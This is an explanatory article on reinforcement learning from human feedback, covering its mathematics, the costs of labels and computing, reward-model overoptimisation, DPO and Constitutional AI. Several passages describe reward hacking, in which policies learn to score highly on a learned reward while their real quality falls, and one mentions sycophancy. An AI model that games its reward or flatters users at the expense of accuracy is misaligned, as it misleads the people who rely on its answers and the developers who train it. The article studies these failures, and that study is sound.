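# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: cost, opacity, centralisation and static models

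## What is RLHF, and which four criticisms are made of it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They first train a language model to predict text, in a long stage called pre-training. The model learns how writing on the internet tends to continue, which often differs from a helpful answer. In RLHF, which comes afterwards, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning: a system tries different things, and a numerical reward makes the behaviour that scores higher more likely.

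*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models by 2023. Critics have since complained that it costs too much, that nobody can fully explain why it works, that only rich developers can do it well, and that the finished model stops learning.

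### Where the method came from

The modern version began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a small feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.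 Part of the advantage of feedback came from longer summaries, about a third of it at the largest model size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, produced InstructGPT by applying the method to the many kinds of instructions that customers had sent to OpenAI. Judges preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

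That last comparison did a lot to make RLHF standard, so it matters who the judges were. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and this pool both supplied the training data and did the main evaluation. Labellers who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and make no claim about human values in general.

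### How a round of training works

The InstructGPT recipe has three steps, and most later accounts of RLHF follow it.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the pre-trained model learns to imitate them.
2. *Reward modelling.* The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers rank them. Any ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which the labeller liked better. A reward model trains on these records until it can give any answer a score.
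3. *Policy optimisation.* The language model, now called the policy, answers some 31,000 further prompts. No person reads the answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The reward model is usually closely related to the policy. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by taking the fine-tuned language model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Using a reward model reduces the cost of human feedback. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and that paying people to watch all of it would be prohibitively expensive. Training a model to imitate a few hours of human judgments made the approach affordable.

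One round consists of collecting feedback, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy. Developers can then show labellers the new policy's answers and start another round. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can continue indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from models that had only been through step 1.

### The mathematics

To turn verdicts into scores, the standard recipe borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

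P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts who wins. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Training the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the verdicts people gave most probable.

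Human judgements are noisy. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 2017 work allowed for noise by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

The policy then has to earn reward without wandering too far from where it started. Write π₀ for the model after supervised fine-tuning and π for the policy in training. The quantity to maximise is

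average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model learned to score. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without such a penalty often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

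This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate from earlier work. For a prompt x and an answer y,

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Put differently, the ideal policy takes the old probabilities and reweights them by reward.

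For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β at 0.5, A's weight is 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, and B's is 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives A a probability of 0.35 and B a probability of 0.65. If β is 0.1 instead, B's multiplier becomes exp(10), about 22,000, and its probability rises above 0.999.

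The policy with β = 0.5 gives B with probability 0.65, even though B is the better answer, because this yields the highest reward after subtracting the penalty, about 0.41. A policy that always gave B would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5, about 0.805, for a net of 0.195. The starting model has no penalty and a net of 0.2.

The same arithmetic shows that errors in the reward model matter more as β falls. If the reward model scores B half a point too high, the error multiplies the odds of B by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and a weaker KL penalty leaves more room for it.

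Computing Z(x) is impractical because real prompts have far too many possible answers, so laboratories turned to PPO, which approximates the best policy by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula describes the best possible policy for a given reward model, but a particular training run may not reach that policy, and the reward model may not be reliable.

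### RLHF in 2026

Developers now treat RLHF as one part of post-training, which is everything done to a model after pre-training. RLHF was always used alongside supervised fine-tuning, and developers have since added two other sources of reward. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human judge. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it passes a test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers RLHF and models trained for step-by-step reasoning in the same part of the book, and treats preference rewards and verifier-based objectives as extensions of one framework.

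In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) judge that RLHF and related methods have largely worked in everyday use, though they say only that the resulting models "appear helpful, harmless, and honest" in many ordinary exchanges. They also review continuing work on reward hacking and on sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of accuracy.

The change makes old evidence harder to use. Measurements from 2022 may come from training in which human preferences supplied nearly all the reward, whereas a 2026 model that critics fault for its "RLHF" may have been trained without anyone comparing answers.

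### A map of the known problems

The survey by Casper and colleagues is the most useful guide to what can go wrong with RLHF. It sorts problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. It also labels each problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental if a full solution would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Casper and colleagues concede that this distinction is not sharp.

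Of the 23 problems on the list, 10 count as fundamental. The reward model has the highest proportion, with four out of five. One is that a single score cannot represent people who disagree; training treats disagreement as noise, so the score favours the majority's preferences. Another is that the score tracks what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. The tractable problems include careless or malicious labellers and a loss of variety in the model's answers.

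Most of the entries concern whether the trained model behaves well, while the four criticisms mostly concern what developers need for the training and what it leaves them with. Cost is listed as a fundamental trade-off between the price and the quality of feedback. Gaps in understanding come up in the discussion of future research, and concentrated wealth and power in a passage on governance. Static models have no entry, and the closest points are a remark that people's preferences change over time and a discussion of how often to collect fresh labels.

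### The four criticisms, stated so that they could be false

Critics mostly make these points separately, and often loosely enough that no evidence could count against them. Stated more exactly, they are:

- **Cost.** A round of RLHF, done to the standard of the large laboratories, takes so much human labour and computing that the expense limits how often developers can repeat it.
- **Opacity.** Nobody understands why RLHF works well enough to predict, before a round of training, how it will change the model's behaviour.
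- **Centralisation.** Only a few rich developers can do RLHF well.
- **Static models.** Once training ends, the model stops improving, however much its users could teach it.

Part of the cost criticism applies to the method itself, because RLHF needs human judgements by definition, and good ones cost more than bad ones. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, go further and say that an accurate reward model would require an impractical amount of feedback. The computing cost seems to depend more on how RLHF is practised. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to training several models and generating answers throughout, which follows from the choice of PPO. The cost claim would be false if a round of RLHF took up only a small part of a developer's budget, or if much cheaper feedback produced equally good models.

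Opacity is a criticism of the method itself, though perhaps not of RLHF in particular. Chaudhari and colleagues write that a full understanding of why RLHF succeeds "remains largely elusive". The closed-form solution above gives the exact ideal result to anyone who knows the old probabilities, the rewards and β, but it takes the rewards as given. It doesn't show what the reward model learned from the comparisons, or how adjusting a network on some prompts changes its answers to others. InstructGPT, for instance, sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few such instructions. That result was welcome, but nobody could have predicted it from the formula. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning produce surprises too, so a critic of RLHF specifically would have to show that it adds to them. A developer who could reliably predict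 the effects of training on a set of preference pairs by examining them would refute the claim that RLHF is opaque. Secrecy makes the problem worse for outsiders, but it comes from how laboratories operate, and Casper and colleagues propose disclosure rules to address it.

The centralisation criticism is almost entirely about practice and economics, since nothing in the mathematics requires a large company. The 2017 experiments with human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of contractors' time per task, and even InstructGPT needed only about 40 labellers. InstructGPT also needed GPT-3, but the cost of pre-training GPT-3 is not a cost of RLHF. Casper and colleagues' warning that AI may concentrate wealth and power in a few hands is about powerful AI systems in general. The narrower claim that RLHF itself causes centralisation is false if teams with modest means can take a model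 pre-trained by others and get results close to those of the large laboratories.

The claim about static models is the weakest of the four if it targets the method, because the method contains no step at which learning has to end. In the 2017 system, the policy practised while people judged its latest behaviour and the reward model updated on their judgements. Christiano and colleagues found that this improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, although it all happened during training and not in a product with users. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately moved to large batches of comparisons, one of two changes meant to improve the quality of their data, after earlier work had produced labels that did not match what the researchers meant by a good summary. Continuous updating also carries a risk, because errors can compound when the policy helps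 to choose the data that trains its own reward model. Casper and colleagues warn that these errors become hard to correct once the policy stops offering varied answers. The claim is therefore best read as a criticism of how laboratories release models. It would be false if released models learned from use, or if new rounds of training followed so quickly that users saw steady improvement.

### The defenders' starting point

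Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, explains his reasons for the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argues that the simplest plausible way to get an AI system to do what people want is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it towards the actions they rate highly. He never expected this simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a capable system might do harm too fast for anyone to correct it. But he says that researchers cannot study those failures properly until someone has built the simple version, and that many proposed fixes use the same components. One such fix is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

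The essay mainly responds to two criticisms that are not among the four: that RLHF hastened dangerous AI by making models more profitable, and that it hides problems instead of solving them. On cost, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and the work was partly meant to test whether they were right. He also thought, as of early 2023, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes. Others disagreed sharply, crediting RLHF with most of what set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3. If Christiano was right, a high price per round of RLHF is harder to justify, because the improvement is smaller.

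## What does one round of RLHF cost?

A round of RLHF takes weeks and requires spending on labels, computing time and salaries. Laboratories publish little about any of these. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives one of the few detailed accounts of buying labels.

### Buying the labels

Developers who want human comparisons can hire their own labellers, but many use a specialist company that recruits and manages them. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers a batch of comparisons each week for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

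Sometimes the comparisons a buyer pays for don't improve its model. The labellers judge answers from that model or a close relative of it, so the buyer needs working training and evaluation software from the first week. A team new to the process may fail to turn the first batches into a better model, and then it spends the last weeks paying for judgements of answers from a model it has little faith in. Postponing is hard because vendors plan their workers' time weeks or months ahead. Lambert also complains that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used to train a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

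The best available figure for the price of one comparison comes from *The state of post-training in 2025*, a January 2025 issue of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert estimated that a human comparison costs roughly $5 to $20, while a judgement by a language model costs less than one cent. At $5 to $20 each, the $500,000 contract buys between 25,000 and 100,000 human comparisons, including any the buyer later discards.

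Larger projects use more comparisons. The earlier Interconnects issue *A recipe for frontier model post-training* gives 100,000 as the old rule of thumb for RLHF. Meta used 1.4 million over five rounds of training for Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model.

| Comparisons | At $5 each | At $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the rule of thumb) | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| 280,000 (an average round of Llama 2) | $1.4 million | $5.6 million |
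| 1.4 million (all of Llama 2) | $7 million | $28 million |

These estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because the amount of work behind "a comparison" varies. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so a labeller who reads just over twice as many answers produces six times as many pairs. But the extra pairs are less useful than fresh ones because they overlap. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

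Collecting comparisons may still cost less than paying people to write example answers. Thomas Scialom, who led the alignment work on Llama 3, told an interviewer that RLHF is cheaper than this alternative and gives better results. According to Interconnects, he would spend his entire alignment data budget on preferences.

### Why one round is not enough

The cost criticism is stronger because a developer can't buy 100,000 comparisons once and use them for good. Meta ran five rounds for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia ran four for its Nemotron model. Lambert thinks much of the reason for repeating rounds is practical, since the vendor delivers in batches anyway and small training runs show early whether a project is on track. The deeper reason is that a reward model goes stale. It learned from judgements of an older model's answers, and training pushes the new model towards kinds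 of answers that nobody has judged.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell.

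For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold reward well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the distance that training has moved the policy, measured as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The first term is the benefit of optimising, but the second grows faster and eventually overtakes it.

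Calculus shows that the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d, so training should stop there. The whole gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain reaches its peak of 1.79 at a distance of 4.5 and falls to zero at a distance of 12.2. A developer who watches only the reward model's score would see nothing wrong at that point.

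Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers that lie outside the reward model's experience. Longer answers might always have been better in the training data, for example, and the reward model then goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Fresh labels on the new policy's answers should fix errors of that sort. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

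R(d) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is β × d × log k. At the distance where a single round would have peaked, the percentage gain doesn't depend on the constants. Two rounds yield 69% more than one, and four rounds yield 139% more. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, but it also doubles the cost of labels if every round needs a full set. Refreshing doesn't change α, which reflects noise that the policy exploits even on familiar kinds of answer.

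Gao and colleagues derived the refresh formula but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add together, and they expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds. The peak has better support. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues fitted the companion formula for this method on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their main reservation is that using a reward model in place of the human leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

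Outside that artificial setting, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had the same problem with a reward model for helpfulness. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to score well while getting worse at complex reasoning. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

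Could a developer buy one very large set of labels instead of refreshing them? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at what extra comparisons are worth when all of them concern answers from one fixed model. They found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning behind it is simple. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of M random answers beats the average by an amount that grows like the square root of log M, and comparisons can't help a developer choose better than that. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow in step with log M, since a smaller allowance wastes information and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

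They tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a reward model as the judge, this time with 70 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the peak gain of their smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well for that model, and the choice between the two formulas makes little difference to a buyer. By this formula, going from 100,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million multiplies the bill by 14 and raises the peak gain by about 11%.

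Together, the two results favour buying labels in instalments. Aouad and colleagues have not yet extended their theory to comparisons collected as the policy changes, or tested it on human judges, so nobody has measured the advantage of fresh labels over a larger stale set in the same experiment. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size did barely better than chance. At Lambert's prices, that many comparisons cost $10,000 to $40,000, and spending less would achieve almost nothing.

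Old preference labels are also hard to reuse for a different model. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to do this on what Interconnects describes as a small paid contract, and failed.

### From labels to a whole project

Lambert also guessed, in a January 2025 Interconnects post, that Meta spent about $10 million to $20 million on all post-training for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, which he said "could be much higher". He based these estimates mainly on headcount and data. Divided by the number of rounds, they come to $2 million to $4 million a round for Llama 2 and over $8 million for Llama 3.1, but the totals include supervised fine-tuning and safety work that would have cost money even without RLHF.

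Neither figure comes from Meta's accounts, and they are hard to reconcile with Lambert's other numbers. At $20 a comparison, Llama 2's labels alone would have cost $28 million, more than his total for the model. In his 2024 newsletter, Lambert estimated that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data alone, based partly on rumours. The estimates are consistent only if Meta paid towards the bottom of his price range, or if his total for Llama 2 is too low.

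Lambert thinks Meta used about as much preference data for Llama 3.1 as for Llama 2, so labels explain little of the increase in cost between them. The models were larger, and the post-training team had grown to about 200 people. Even if labels cost $28 million, more than $22 million went on other things. A team of 200 would cost $50 million a year at an illustrative average salary of $250,000.

Ai2, a research institute where Lambert has worked, bought no human data for its Tülu 3 project, yet he estimates that the project cost over $1 million. A developer who got every label free would still face that kind of expense.

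### How much computing does it take?

Until about 2024, the computing for RLHF was a small expense. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine doing a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of the pre-training figure. They called the cost modest and argued that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

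RLHF on small models takes very little compute. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods cheaply, PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). That is under 16 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

The share was even lower for DeepSeek's V3 model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole training, of which post-training took 5,000, or 0.2%. At $2 per GPU-hour, a common rate, post-training cost $10,000. This covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only for the final run. DeepSeek had also saved some effort by copying reasoning ability from its R1 models.

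DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1, on 512 processors for about 198 hours. That is 101,000 GPU-hours, about 20 times as much as all of V3's post-training. The finished R1 took another 41,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's training at 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training, and reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Lambert estimates that post-training could take 40% or more of the total computation for models like o1. DeepSeek was still expanding post-training at the end of 2025, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits this larger computation, among other things, for results comparable to GPT-5's.

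Nearly all of this growth comes from training on verifiable rewards, so critics of RLHF shouldn't attribute it to human feedback. (R1 is a mixed case because DeepSeek also used a helpfulness reward model.) *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, shows the difference most clearly because it lists the stages separately. Its stage with verifiable rewards took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. Further pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation took 327 GPU-hours in total.

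Most of those hours went on writing answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and in the Cantonese project generation took over 80% of the time in each training step. The larger model wrote about 3,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt on average, but a few attempts reached the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. Calculating the rewards takes far less time, about 11 seconds in total for 150 steps in an earlier, shorter stage.

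Laboratories pay for all this because extra computation on checkable problems keeps producing gains for a long time. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly with maths problems, and fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent and R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves. R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such forecasts work well up to about twice the computation in maths, and less well in coding and planning. It also notes that most developers run out of computation long before reaching the ceiling.

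Learned reward models have a much weaker record. For *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models with between 9 and 200 billion parameters. The reward kept rising during training, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning, and 52.3 after PPO with a reward model of the same size and four sampled answers per prompt. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average reached 53.5, and sampling 16 answers instead of four added only another 0.1.

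Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, which they expected because a stronger model has less to learn from the same reward model.

Hou and colleagues conclude that current RLHF does not scale, and suspect that errors in the reward model are the cause. Their conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence. They kept the reward model fixed while the policy trained, so they observed diminishing returns only within a round. A developer who collected new labels might have seen further gains. Most of their benchmarks also have right answers, but people use RLHF largely for qualities that can't be marked right or wrong. Extra computing within a round soon stops being worth the money, which is better spent on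 judgements. Their reward models kept improving as they added more varied prompts.

Repeated runs also add to the cost. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, puts post-training at about nine days and says its developers ran every stage several times because the theory is too undeveloped to predict the right settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour, and they needed only one of the four results. Comparing only final runs therefore understates the computing, just as counting only the labels used to train the final model understates the labelling.

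### Do labels cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computation in 2024. They compared the combined revenue of major labelling vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the combined reported cost of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

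The two figures in the ratio cover different things. The vendors' revenue comes from every customer and every project, successful or not, while the computing figure covers only the final training runs of a handful of models. Zhu and Kang state in footnotes that the computing figure excludes the research before those runs and the cost of building data centres. If experiments used as much computing as the final runs, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The revenue also comes from written answers, test questions and problems for reasoning models, so even a corrected ratio would not be specific to RLHF.

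Their growth estimate has a similar weakness. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because Mercor's annual revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so an extra $99 million at Mercor could not have multiplied total spending by anything near 88. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates than growth in total spending.

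Zhu and Kang add two case studies. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and trained on some 140,000 problems. At $100 a problem, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, the examples would have cost $60,000, 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the $100 is an assumption about what a human would have charged, and that developers can also copy such data from another model. They point out that the labels would still cost more than the computing at $10 each. At a cent each, however, MiniMax's data would cost $1,400, far less than the computing. Both cases involve reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked, rather than on people's comparisons of answers.

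Their claim is probably still right in direction for RLHF proper, and simpler figures support it. V3's post-training computing cost $10,000, a fiftieth of Lambert's small contract. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days, which was trivial next to the computing used to train GPT-3, but their 40 contractors had to read and rank answers to 33,000 prompts. Developers can therefore cut the cost of a round of RLHF most by replacing human judgements. If they train mainly on verifiable rewards, the largest savings will come from generating answers more cheaply.

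### Small sums for a large laboratory

The obvious reply to the cost criticism is that the leading laboratories can afford all of this. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short forum post, argues that laboratories have plenty of money and already pay professionals for data on things like how to use PowerPoint, so they could pay scholars to write out careful moral reasoning. The post contains no figures and is about written reasoning, but the sums above support its premise that laboratories have the money. Scale AI's revenue in 2024 would have paid for about 1,700 contracts of the size Lambert describes. Developers who spend on that scale are unlikely to skip a further round of RLHF because of $500,000, or even $5 million.

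Time and people are more likely to hold them back. Paying more does not shorten a six-week delivery, vendors allocate their best labellers well in advance, and Lambert believes that few organisations have the staff and expertise to make full use of the data. Smaller teams face the same delays, and for them the money matters too. They would be risking half a million dollars on comparisons that may not improve the model until the fifth week, and vendors tend to serve their largest customers first.

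## Which methods make this training cheaper, and what do they give up?

A team that can't risk half a million dollars on comparisons can save money either by simplifying the training or by getting its judgements from something cheaper than people. The best-known simplification is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Deriving DPO

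DPO starts from the exact solution in the first section, where the ideal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). That formula turns rewards into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a set of rewards. An answer's implied reward is high if the policy gives that answer more often than the starting model did.

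The awkward term is Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt. The Z(x) term is the same in both scores, so it disappears in the subtraction. Write w for the answer the labeller preferred and l for the other one. The gap is

g = β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l))

and the policy's implied chance of the labeller's verdict is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of that chance, averaged over all the pairs. Developers train a reward model in the same way, but in DPO the parameters they adjust are the policy's own.

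The earlier two-answer example shows that the algebra works. The starting model gave A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and with β at 0.5 the ideal policy gave them 0.35 and 0.65. Without the shared term, B's implied reward is 0.5 × ln(0.65/0.2), or 0.59, and A's is 0.5 × ln(0.35/0.8), or −0.41. The gap between them is 1, the same as the reward gap that produced this policy.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy currently is about the pair. At the start g is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 2, and is 0.88 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without these weights could cause the model to degenerate.

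### What DPO saves, and how it compares with PPO

PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. It also generates new answers throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy and the frozen copy, and it trains on existing answers. It doesn't reduce the cost of labels, because somebody still has to compare those answers.

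In theory, DPO gives up no quality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO on summaries and short dialogues. In a real training run, though, the policy never gets feedback on its own new answers, so the stored comparisons become outdated, much as a reward model does.

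*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training a 13-billion-parameter model with each on the same five preference datasets and testing the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety on average, but that gain came entirely from one dataset, built from volunteers' votes on the Chatbot Arena website. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

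The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The model's average score started at 56.8. After DPO training, it ranged from 51.5 with the worst of 14 datasets to 61.0 with the best. The worst was a later set of Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best was synthetic and had separate ratings for different qualities of each answer. A developer with a fixed budget would have gained more from choosing better comparisons than from paying for PPO.

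Later researchers have tried to fix DPO's mismatch between old answers and the new policy. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), some methods keep the stored pairs but give less weight to answers the current policy would be unlikely to write. Others, such as iterative DPO, collect new answers from the policy as it changes. This reduces the mismatch, but the developer again has to pay to generate the answers and have a person or an automated judge evaluate them.

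### Constitutional AI, step by step

Replacing the human judge can save far more, since labels were the largest expense in ordinary RLHF. In the best-known early attempt, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out to train a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles in plain English and used a language model to apply them.

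The first stage produces better examples to imitate:

1. A model that ordinary RLHF has already made helpful answers prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. Many of its answers are harmful.
2. The same model criticises its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from the constitution.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times with different principles.
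4. The developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the final versions.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer because this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites the answer to advise against it.

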